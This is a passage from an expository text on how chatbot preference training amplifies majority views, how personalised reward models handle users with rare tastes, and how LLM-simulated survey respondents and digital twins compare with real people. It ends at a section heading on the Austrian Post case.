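The scores usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the probability is 73%, and if it leads by three points, 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A held-out test checks the model only on people like the raters and on requests like the ones they saw.

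### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a request has only two possible answers, A and B, and a share *p* of raters prefers A. The reward model matches this share when A's score minus B's score is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points.

The company then trains the chatbot to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the chatbot can drift into odd text that happens to score well. The penalty is a number *b* times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*r*/*b*), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

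If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*b*). Putting in the lead from the first step turns this into (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*b*), so the trained chatbot gives answer A with probability

*p*^(1/*b*) / (*p*^(1/*b*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*b*))

With *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result and reports that developers typically set *b* between 0.01 and 0.1.

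| Raters who prefer A | Chatbot gives A, *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically always |

This is a very strong form of majority amplification. It happens even though the reward model has recorded the 60–40 split perfectly, because the second stage of training causes the distortion. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because both methods have the same best solution.

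Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55%, education and training 20%, a universal basic income 15%, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. Under their formula for several answers, with *b* at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give each answer, a chatbot would give one of the three less popular answers about once in 23,000 responses.

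Real chatbots won't match these figures exactly. The derivation assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, but developers often stop earlier. With more than two answers, it also assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out cycles in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The starting model also rarely gives both answers equally often. If it gave A, the majority's answer, only 10% of the time, training with *p* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1 would raise that to about 87%. From 1%, the same training would raise it to only 37%.

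The penalty keeps the chatbot close to what the starting model would write and also keeps its answers varied. The remedy Slocum and colleagues propose, Soft Preference Learning, controls these two effects separately, with one setting, *b*, for closeness and another, *a*, for variety. When there are two answers and the starting model gives each equally often, the exponent 1/*b* in the formula becomes 1/*a*. Setting *a* to 1 then makes the chatbot give each answer as often as raters prefer it, and *b* can stay small.

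In the paper's experiments, too much variety made the answers worse, and the method worked best somewhere between the usual setting and full proportionality. In one of the paper's examples, *a* is twice *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the model would then give a 60% majority's answer 88% of the time instead of 98%. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the DPO-trained model kept calling the doctor Amelia. The model trained with the new method varied the name and the relationship more, and its text was still readable.

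Even a perfectly proportional chatbot would serve individual users badly. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a chatbot that randomly gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would match the user's preference 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always gave A. Proportionality ensures that minority answers still appear, which matters for political questions, but giving them to the users who want them requires a guess about each user.

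### One set of tastes, many mixtures

Personalised reward models apply matrix completion to chatbot users. They keep a row for each person, and assume that a few hidden factors, as in the film ratings, explain how the rows differ. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF. It calculates user *i*'s score for an answer as

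*r*ᵢ = λᵢ₁φ₁ + λᵢ₂φ₂ + … + λᵢ_Jφ_J

Each φ is a base function, which scores the text the same way for everyone. Each λ is a weight for how much this user cares about that score. Suppose one base function measures brevity and another formality, and Maya's weights are 1.2 and −0.5. A short, formal answer that scores 1 on both gets 0.7 from her, and a long, casual answer that scores −1 on both gets −0.7. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would prefer the short one with about 80% probability.

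PReF works in these steps:

1. Many people compare the same pairs of answers, and the program records who chose what in a table.
2. A standard factorisation of the table gives a first estimate of the base scores and of each person's weights.
3. A neural network learns to calculate the base scores from the text, so that it can score new answers. The program adjusts the network and the weights together to fit the recorded choices, with a penalty on large weights.
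4. A new user compares 10 to 20 pairs. The program picks each pair to reduce its uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible.
5. The program estimates the weights from these choices, leaving the base functions alone.
6. The chatbot produces answers that score highly with those weights.

In one test, 15 carefully chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained only on one person's choices needed over 500.

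LoRe uses almost the same formula, but requires each user's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1, so that everyone is a blend of the base functions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) also use blends in *PAL*. In one version, each user has an ideal point on a map of answers and prefers the answers closest to it. That point must be a mixture of the points of a few prototype users. They acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to a new user who falls outside every possible mixture. Someone whose tastes are more extreme than any prototype, or run in a direction the prototypes don't cover, gets the nearest available blend.

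The methods also start from different assumptions about a user who has not answered any questions. PReF's penalty pulls unknown weights towards zero, which amounts to assuming that the user is indifferent between all responses. PAL can start new users at the average of existing users. The canteen could fill in Ana's missing rating for the stew in the same two ways, and the faults are the same.

### Tests on people and tests on models of people

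Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer compared pairs of answers to 30 requests. PReF used the first 15 comparisons to learn the person's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between an answer from the language model GPT-4o and a revision of it selected to suit them. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some chose it nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent.

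The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. Young scientists may share a liking for, say, confident and concise answers, in which case a single revision for all of them might have won as often. A fairer test would compare each volunteer's personalised answer with one chosen for a different volunteer. The base functions also came from 84 users simulated by GPT-4o, each with two traits, such as preferring verbose and polite answers. The volunteers supplied their own weights, but the method could only represent their preferences as combinations of functions learned from those simulated users.

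A larger test used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people from 75 countries. It provided very little evidence about a diverse public, because a language model simulated the participants' choices. PReF needs different people to compare the same pair of answers, and no two participants had done so because each had held their own conversations. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o each participant's profile, including age, religion, values and the kind of chatbot they said they wanted, and had it choose as that person would. For each of 2,262 controversial requests, they took an existing answer, had another language model, Qwen, rewrite it to suit a randomly chosen participant, and collected 50 simulated choices between the two versions. The resulting choices, about 110,000 in all, covered only about 3% of the possible combinations of participants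 and answer pairs.

This evaluation did not use the participants' real choices between answers. GPT-4o imputed preferences to them from their profiles, and PReF's task was to predict those imputed preferences. A language model also judged the final answers. It rated PReF's answers better than unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time after ten responses from a simulated user. Answers based on instructions that the participants had written themselves won only 61.9% of the time. Taken at face value, these results would mean that imputed preferences serve people better than expressed ones, but no one asked the participants which answers they preferred. PReF's score also doesn't show how closely simulated respondents resemble the people they imitate.

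LoRe's test on PRISM is much better evidence, because Bose and colleagues used the participants' own choices. They split 1,286 people into two equal groups, learned the base functions from one and tested LoRe on both, with fewer than four training examples per person on average. In the first group, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of the held-out choices, compared with 70.8% for PAL and 62.5% for one shared reward model. LoRe did equally well in the second group, but PAL fell to 59.0%, slightly below the shared model's 61.0%.

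As in other held-out tests, the choices come only from conversations that participants chose to start, and the 71.0% is an average, so the method could still make things worse for some people.

PAL did far better in another test, where it predicted about 92% of new users' choices between summaries of Reddit posts after ten examples from each user. But nobody had expressed those preferences either. They came from a rule that made a majority prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. The test shows that PAL can quickly identify which of two known groups a person belongs to. Real users don't come sorted into groups, and a company wouldn't know in advance that they differed over length.

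### Users with rare tastes

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined users individually. In its main dataset, eight existing reward models simulated users. Seven usually sided with the majority, but User 8 agreed with it only 33% of the time. User 8's preferences were consistent, but a shared reward model trained on everyone's choices had learned the other users' preferences instead. It correctly predicted only 35% of User 8's choices, which is worse than chance.

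How much personalisation helped User 8 varied widely by method. Personalized RM, which had the best average accuracy, reached 57% for User 8 and at least 83% for everyone else. A separate model trained only on User 8's choices reached 71%. Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which trains a program to infer tastes from a few examples, reached 81% for User 8 but only 46% for User 2, whose preferences the shared model had predicted well. VPL apparently did not personalise its predictions, since it scored exactly the same as the shared model for all eight users.

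Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found the same problem in a larger simulated population. They gave each of 500 users one of five preferred answer styles. The academic style went to 60% of users, the business style to 25%, and three others, including a literary one, to 5% each. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the users' choices.

| Method | Users with rare styles | Users with common styles |
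|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 31% | 79% |
| VPL | 31% | 77% |
| GPO | 34% | 78% |
| P-RLHF, which learns a code for each user | 70% | 78% |
| PAFO | 74% | 79% |

The label "personalised" is therefore little evidence that a model works for unusual people. VPL and GPO had information about each user and still predicted rare tastes about as badly as a model with none. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which adds up errors over the whole dataset, so most corrections to the model come from common tastes. GPO failed here after succeeding with User 8, which suggests that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the data.

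PAFO first trains a model on everybody, then trains a separate copy further on each minority group. Each copy becomes a specialist that works well for its own group and badly for others. In this population, a specialist alone predicted 83% of choices for rare styles but only 49% for common ones. PAFO therefore trains a single final model to imitate whichever specialist fits each user in the training data. In new situations, the final model requires the user's history but not a group label.

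Training with PAFO requires knowing which users belong to a minority, which is easy only in a simulation. In their second dataset, Zhao and colleagues measured how common a user's tastes were by checking whether each of the other 99 simulated users would have made the same choices. A company with real users would lack much of this data, so it would have to guess which users were unusual with the kind of model that is worst at predicting them.

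Both studies' results on minority preferences came entirely from simulated users, who were perfectly consistent, unlike real people. The results show that these methods can fail people with rare tastes and that better methods can recover much of the loss, but not how large the loss is among people who use chatbots.

New users are also difficult to model, since most methods need plenty of data. In Dong and colleagues' tests, using the reward model of the most similar existing user was about as accurate as using the shared model (73% to 75%, against 74%). GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons from the new user, close to the 85% that individual models reached with far more data.

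Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", meaning that personalised reward models get worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers. After training on a dataset of sharply opposed tastes, individual models' accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on safety and from 84% to 77% on reasoning. But the accuracy of the shared model, trained on the same data, fell further, to 70% and 58%, so the loss probably comes more from the training data than from personalisation.

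### What silence means

Few people want to answer 15 questions before using a chatbot, but a company can learn from what they do while using it. A user may copy an answer, ask for another version, rephrase the request or close the window. Engineers call these actions implicit feedback. The company can log them in millions of conversations without interrupting anybody, and train a reward model on them.

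Copying an answer is weaker evidence of a user's preferences than choosing between two answers, because the user saw only one and had nothing to compare it with. Copying shows that the user had some use for the text, but they may have wanted it as an example of a bad answer.

Silence is much harder to interpret than an action such as copying an answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 satisfy the user and 400 don't. Satisfied users copy the answer 30% of the time and dissatisfied users 5% of the time. The company will see 180 + 20 = 200 copies, 90% of them from satisfied users, so a copy is good evidence of satisfaction. But 420 of the 800 uncopied answers were also satisfactory, so a program that treats silence as dislike will be wrong about more than half of them.

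These errors are more common for some tasks than others. Programmers copy code because they need to paste it somewhere, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg reads the answer and goes to the kitchen. Someone worried about a rash may close the window because the answer was reassuring or because it was useless. If the company rewards copying, its reward model will learn to favour whatever people paste and to treat users who came for advice or conversation as dissatisfied. Feedback is not missing at random, because whether a user leaves any depends on how much they liked the answer, as well as on the task and their habits.

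Koren and colleagues, who explained the film-rating method, suggest a partial solution for implicit feedback. The program records each item as "probably likes" or "probably not interested" and weights each record by how much confidence it deserves. In the example, if each copy counts fully and each silence counts a tenth as much, the program estimates that 200 out of 280 answers, or 71%, were satisfactory. If each silence counts a quarter as much, the estimate is 50%. The true figure is 60%, and nothing in the log indicates which weight would produce it.

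To set the weight, the company has to ask users. It could put a short question to a random sample of those who did nothing, though some of them would ignore that too. It could also show two versions of an answer to randomly chosen groups and compare how often people copy each. Most differences in habits then cancel out, because both groups contain a similar mix of users, from programmers to people asking how to boil an egg. But people might still copy one version more because it is easier to copy, for example because it puts everything in a box.

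### Raters without an opinion

Paid comparisons avoid the problem of silence because raters have to choose, but a rater with no view produces an answer that looks like any other. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the ratings used in chatbot training are not genuine preferences for this reason. When they removed inconsistent raters, the majority label for harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

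Ratings from people who have no view may do little damage if they are random. Suppose that of 100 raters, 36 prefer answer A, 24 prefer B and 40 have no view. If the 40 split evenly, A gets 56% of the votes, compared with 60% among raters with a view. But if the 40 all use a rule of thumb, such as picking the longer answer, and B is longer, B wins by 64 to 36. With *b* at 0.1, the amplification formula implies that the chatbot then gives answer B 99.7% of the time, even though most raters with a view preferred A.

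The 18.6% figure needs a comparison, though, because removing raters can change a majority by chance. If nine people split 5–4 and someone removes two at random, the majority flips 28% of the time. If removing the same number of consistent raters flipped nearly as many labels, the result would mainly show how many prompts had close votes. Either way, a company that treats such labels as the public's view of harm is relying on labels that can change when a few raters are removed.

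The worry is older than chatbots. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse studied people who had answered the same survey questions several times over four years. On some issues their answers changed so much that Converse concluded many had no real opinion and were answering almost at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions, and that people's underlying attitudes were fairly stable.

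Achen's point applies to chatbot ratings too. A rater who calls a joke harmful on Monday and harmless on Friday may have no view about it, but they may also have misread it, changed their mind, or taken "harmful" to mean something different the second time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts inconsistency even in people who have preferences. If a rater's score for A is 0.41 points higher than for B, they will choose A 60% of the time, and two independent answers will disagree 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater with no preference. To tell the two raters apart reliably, a researcher would have to ask the same question about 200 times, and nobody would answer it afresh each time.

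Consistency also doesn't prove that a preference exists. A rater may always pick the longer answer out of habit, as some shoppers do with products. And if people partly construct their preferences when asked, as in the experiments with bets, a rater may consistently make one choice under one wording of a question and a different choice under another.

A single rating from an inconsistent rater is therefore weak evidence of what they prefer, but they may still have a preference, so discarding such raters is risky. They may include people working in a second language, or people who hesitate because they can see both sides, and a panel without them would be more decisive than the public it represents. It would be safer to ask some questions twice, swap the order of the answers and offer "no view" as a reply. The company could then give less weight to inconsistent ratings and check whose influence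 this reduces.

Asking each rater the same question several times would also show whether amplification does any harm. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, 60 people may firmly want A and 40 firmly want B, or all 100 may lean slightly towards A and each choose it 60% of the time. A shared reward model gives A the same score in both cases. A chatbot that nearly always gives A would give 40 people an answer they don't want in the first case, but would give everyone the answer they lean towards in the second. Slocum and colleagues accept that some amplification can usefully remove noise. In the dataset they trained on, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and they cite research that attributes much of this to random error. A developer with only one rating per person can't tell how much of the disagreement is random.

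### Permission to train on a guess

A chatbot's guess about a user's preferences does little to limit what the user sees within a conversation, because a user who dislikes an answer can ask for another. Training on such guesses can limit users more, because it can make some answers so improbable that no user will see them. Users can ask for a literary style if they think of it, but they are less likely to ask for an argument they have never heard.

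Training on one person's behaviour also affects other people. A volunteer who answers PReF's questions knows that they are expressing preferences, and the weights apply only to them. Someone who copies a recipe has not agreed to have that behaviour used to train a shared reward model, which affects the answers strangers get. Norval and Henderson's condition that people give informed permission beforehand seems reasonable here too, and a line in the terms of service would hardly meet it.

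Unlike shared models, personalised models could let users inspect what the model has inferred about them. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe PReF's base functions, which produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". A chatbot could show Maya that it has inferred she prefers short, casual answers, and let her adjust this with sliders. Her corrections would be expressed preferences, and would also catch errors that a held-out test might miss. Because the labels are a language model's interpretation, the sliders would need testing to check that they change what their labels describe.

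Even accurate weights describe a user's preferences only among the options the user was given. If Maya picked the more reassuring of two answers 15 times, the program may correctly predict that she will do so again. But when she asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, she wants to be told if they are unsafe, even though that answer is less reassuring.

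## Simulated survey respondents

Some companies now sell simulated respondents as a replacement for surveys. A researcher describes a person to a language model, asks the model a question and records its reply as that person's answer. Shenfeld and colleagues used this technique when they had GPT-4o choose between answers on behalf of real chatbot users. The person being simulated may never have heard of the survey, whereas someone who votes on a few proposals in an online consultation has at least taken part in it.

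### Three ways to describe a person

The simplest description of a respondent is a list of demographic facts. In *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) told an early version of ChatGPT to adopt personas with particular demographic and political characteristics, then asked how each persona felt about various social and political groups. Two people who fit the same description get the same forecast, apart from randomness in the chatbot's word choice.

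A digital twin uses one person's past answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked more than 2,000 Americans roughly 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. To make a prediction, the model reads everything that person answered, about 128,000 characters of text.

The third kind of description is a long interview. With all three kinds, the researcher usually puts the description into the prompt and doesn't change the model. The model uses what it learned from other people's writing to fill in whatever the description doesn't cover.

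### A thousand interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans to match the population on age, race, region, education and other characteristics. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, using a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script began with "Tell me the story of your life" and moved on to subjects such as policing, with follow-up questions that depended on the answers. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

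The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model read each person's interview transcript and answered the same questions.

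The simulated respondents, which the paper calls agents, picked the person's own survey answer 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the result that made the study famous. It means the agents were 85% as good at reproducing people's answers as the people were themselves, though they still got about 31 answers in 100 wrong.

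The division is reasonable, because nobody can expect a model to predict an answer that the person gives differently from one fortnight to the next. But scores can exceed 1. Suppose a man says yes to a question nine times in ten, at random. Two of his answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time and score 1.10. The lower end of the scale is also misleading, because picking answers at random would have scored about 0.33, and agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interview therefore added 0.14, or roughly 11 more correct answers in every 100.

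In 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper and repeated the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Accuracy with the interviews hardly changed, at 69.4%. Removing four fifths of each transcript at random lowered it only to 67.1%. The first version had found interviews more useful than survey answers, but with the newer model the two were equally good, and combining them added about three points. (Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, though they collected the data before that.)

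### The same twins on new questions

Toubia and colleagues' twins also did well at first, reaching 87% of the retest benchmark on questions held back from the original survey. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), many of them from the same team, then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants to join 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and had each twin answer the same questions as its human counterpart.

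They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

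| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the past answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The extra answers helped somewhat with ranking people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The twins' averages weren't very good either. Peng and colleagues estimate that surveying roughly ten real people would give an average about as close to the truth.

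Twins reached 87% in one test and looked this poor in another partly because the tests measured performance differently. The first test didn't compare the twins with a model that knew only demographics, so nobody could tell how much of the 87% came from knowing the individual. Correlations can mislead in a similar way. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question.

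Suppose Asha rates three statements 7, 5 and 2, and Tom rates them 6, 4 and 1. A model that ignores individual differences gives both of them the same twin, which answers 6, 5 and 1. The twin's answers have a correlation of 0.98 with each person's because they reflect which statements are popular, but they don't distinguish Asha from Tom. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about personality questionnaires, where models often had a low average error while giving answers close to what people in general would say.

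The questions also differed. The General Social Survey is famous, and a language model may have been trained on a good deal of text about how people answer it. In Peng and colleagues' studies, twins were strongly influenced by a default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, which suggests they were partly reproducing the published result. Some answers were also in Park and colleagues' interviews. They removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but estimate that the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring about four in ten. Predicting answers from an interview is legitimate, but it won't help with a subject the person never mentioned.

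A better model with better information closes some of the gap. In the 2026 revision, a simulation given only demographics agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time, much as Peng and colleagues had found. A simulation given both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time, which is evidence that its predictions were tailored to individuals. In the economic games, though, none of the simulations predicted people's choices more closely than the average player's choice did.

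People's past answers may also reveal less about their new ones than the number of past answers suggests. Peng and colleagues trained an ordinary statistical model on up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question and all their earlier answers. The correlation between its predictions for other people and their actual answers stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation of 0.20 is respectable by comparison, particularly as they were given no answers to the new question, but it would still be a poor basis for inferring what Asha thinks.

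Other 2026 tests show where simulations can be trusted a little more. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used Dutch panel members' earlier answers to predict their later ones. The simulations did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common answer patterns, and worst on subjective questions and rare responses. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) found that a method carried over to new people and new products in a pricing study, but it doesn't show that the method works for other kinds of question.

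### When everyone in a group agrees

A simulation can get a group's average exactly right and still misrepresent the group. Suppose 100 people rate a plan from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and 25 give it a 1, 50 give it a 3 and 25 give it a 5. If all 100 simulated people give it a 3, the average is 3 in both cases, but an official who uses the simulation to count strong opponents will find none instead of 25.

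A simulation can also make the opposite error. If real answers ran from 1 to 3 and the simulation added 2 to each, the average would be wrong but the amount of disagreement would be right. An analyst who knew the size of that error could subtract it. Subtraction couldn't recover the opponents in the first case, because every simulated answer is the same.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four language models' answers with human answers, in studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. It found that the models made members of a group sound more alike than they are, which it calls flattening. It also found misportrayal, where a model asked to speak as a member of a group may give what outsiders say about that group. People rarely state their identity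 when they write online, so a model answering as a blind woman may have more text about blind people to draw on than text identifiably written by them.

Giving a model more information about each person reduces flattening but does not remove it. Peng and colleagues' twins were each given hundreds of past answers, yet they varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' revised study, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% of that of the human answers when the model was given only demographics, and 87% when it was given the interviews and surveys.

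Simulated people are also too consistent in their politics. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real participants, 0.57 for simulations given only their demographics, and 0.38 for simulations given the full information. Simulated conservatives hold fewer liberal opinions than real ones do. A simulation can therefore make people within a group too similar and the groups too different. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

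Flattening can be unfair, and it can also lead researchers to run experiments that are too small. Researchers usually express an experiment's effect as a multiple of the spread in people's answers, so too little spread makes effects look larger than they are. Even the best-informed simulations in the revised study overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. The number of participants needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a researcher who relied on an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

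Simulated answers are less accurate for some groups than for others. In a companion part of the Pew study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues report especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than the survey's overall average would have been. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

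A model trained on real surveys can beat the average that Ratto's models lost to, at least on familiar kinds of question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that predicts what share of a group will choose each option. On questions it had not seen, from survey series it had trained on, about 4.5 in every 100 predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real result. Using the national figure for every group would have misplaced 5.6. These predictions don't show which members of the group would choose which option.

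### Correcting the total

A researcher who only wants a total can correct a simulation by asking some real people. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method under the name "prediction-powered inference" in 2023, but *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) points out that survey statisticians have combined samples with predictions in similar ways for decades.

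Suppose a city wants to know how many residents support a congestion charge:

1. A model simulates every resident, and 70% of the simulated residents support the charge.
2. The city picks 200 residents at random and asks them. Of these, 58% support it.
3. The city looks up what the simulation predicted for the same 200 people, which was 68%. The simulation was therefore 10 points too high.
4. The city subtracts 10 points from the original 70% and gets 60%.

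In general,

corrected share = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people who answered

which here is 70 + (58 − 68) = 60. The city doesn't simply report 58% because its 200 residents were, according to the simulation, slightly less keen on the charge than the city as a whole. The correction puts those two points back.

Whether this is more accurate than ignoring the simulation depends on how often the simulation gets individuals' answers wrong. The 200 real answers alone have a margin of error of about 6.8 points either way. Suppose the simulation got 40 of the 200 wrong, counting 30 opponents as supporters and 10 supporters as opponents. The corrected figure would then have a margin of about 6.0 points, the same as about 256 real answers alone. If the predictions were unrelated to people's real views, the simulation would get about 94 wrong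 and the margin would grow to 9.4 points. In this example, the simulation helps only if it gets fewer than about 51 of the 200 wrong.

*Beyond the Mean* (2026) mentions a version with a tuning factor, λ, that gives poor predictions less weight. The estimate becomes 58 + λ(70 − 68), so it's 60% when λ is 1 and 58% when λ is 0, because a λ of 0 ignores the simulation. With 40 people misread, the best value of λ is about 0.62, which gives an estimate of 59.2% with a margin of 5.5 points.

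All of this requires the 200 respondents to be a random sample of the population the city wants to estimate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) states that both samples must come from a common distribution. Suppose the simulation is right about the half of the city that likes answering surveys and 20 points too high about the other half, so its overall estimate is 10 points too high. If all 200 answers come from the first half, the measured error is zero, and the city will publish the uncorrected 70% and say it checked the figure against real people.

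Even if the city draws names at random, its survey can be biased when many people don't reply and would have answered differently from those who do. Their answers are then missing not at random, and adding simulated people doesn't help. If the city deliberately over-samples some districts, however, it knows each resident's chance of selection and can weight the answers accordingly.

### Correcting a person

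The 10-point error among the 200 residents means that the simulation counted 20 more supporters than there were. Many different sets of mistakes could produce that difference:

| Opponents counted as supporters | Supporters counted as opponents | People misread | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 (10%) | 60% |
| 30 | 10 | 40 (20%) | 60% |
| 84 | 64 | 148 (74%) | 60% |

The basic correction gives the same total every time, even though the last simulation is wrong about nearly three people in four. The city can see which of its 200 respondents the simulation got wrong because it has their answers, but it can't do this for anyone else. In a city of 10,000 adults, correcting support from 70% to 60% means there are 1,000 more opponents than the simulation counted, but the correction doesn't identify any of them. If the city wrote to thank each simulated supporter, it couldn't use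 the corrected total to work out which letters to leave out.

A correction for the whole city may not hold for part of it. If the simulation is 20 points too high for one half and right for the other, subtracting 10 points everywhere leaves both halves off by 10 points. The city could correct each group separately, but a minority that makes up a tenth of the population will have only about 20 members in a random sample of 200, and the margin of error from 20 answers can be as large as 22 points. A simulation often has the least information about small groups, so the city would have to survey more of their members than a random sample would include.

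*Beyond the Mean* reports accuracy separately for the total, for the relationships between different answers and for individuals. A simulation that is accurate for the total may still be inaccurate for the other two.

### A claim to be asked

Most people don't take part in any given opinion poll, and it would be odd for them to feel wronged. If a government wants only a total, a person who isn't in the sample has no obvious claim to be asked. She can fairly expect the total to be about right and its publisher to be honest about how it was produced.

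A simulation with no real respondents takes away a resident's chance to influence the published figure. In a random poll, she has the same chance as everyone else of being picked, and if she and her neighbours change their minds, the next poll can show it. A model trained last year can't reflect that change unless someone gives it new information. Asking 200 random residents restores the public's influence on the figure, which is a reason to do it even when the simulation has been accurate so far.

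The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that "a core philosophical point of polling is that we ask real people". This works better as an argument about honesty than as one about individuals, where it is too strong because polls leave nearly everybody out. "Sixty per cent of residents support the charge" implies that residents said so, and a newspaper reader has no way of knowing that a model produced the figure. Pew's own rule is that it does not create or model synthetic public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

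People whose interviews or past answers become digital twins have a stronger claim. A twin can answer questions the person would have refused to discuss, and can keep answering them for years. Park and colleagues' participants consented only to academic research, and the team has not released the interviews or the simulations built from them. A company that made twins from its customers' old surveys without asking would have no such permission, even if it published only totals.

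The case for asking people also gets stronger when developers use simulated answers to train a system. Training can treat each answer as a separate example of what somebody wants, so individual errors that cancel out in a poll total may all affect the system. A later survey can correct a poll result, but learning that support was 10 points too high doesn't tell a developer which training examples to remove. If the simulated answers also leave out minority views, the amplification that Slocum and colleagues describe starts from an already exaggerated majority.

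Replacing a consultation is different again, because a consultation also lets residents question the plan, suggest another one and hold someone to an answer. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes the Collective Intelligence Project's work on testing whether models reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, including minority and dissenting views. That is a much better test than checking averages, but even if a model passed it, residents would still lose that role in the decision. For example, a resident may point out that the new bus stop is on the wrong side of the road for the clinic, and the city would not learn this from a simulated resident's rating of the stop on a scale from 1 to 5.

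## Party leanings assigned to voters: the Austrian Post case

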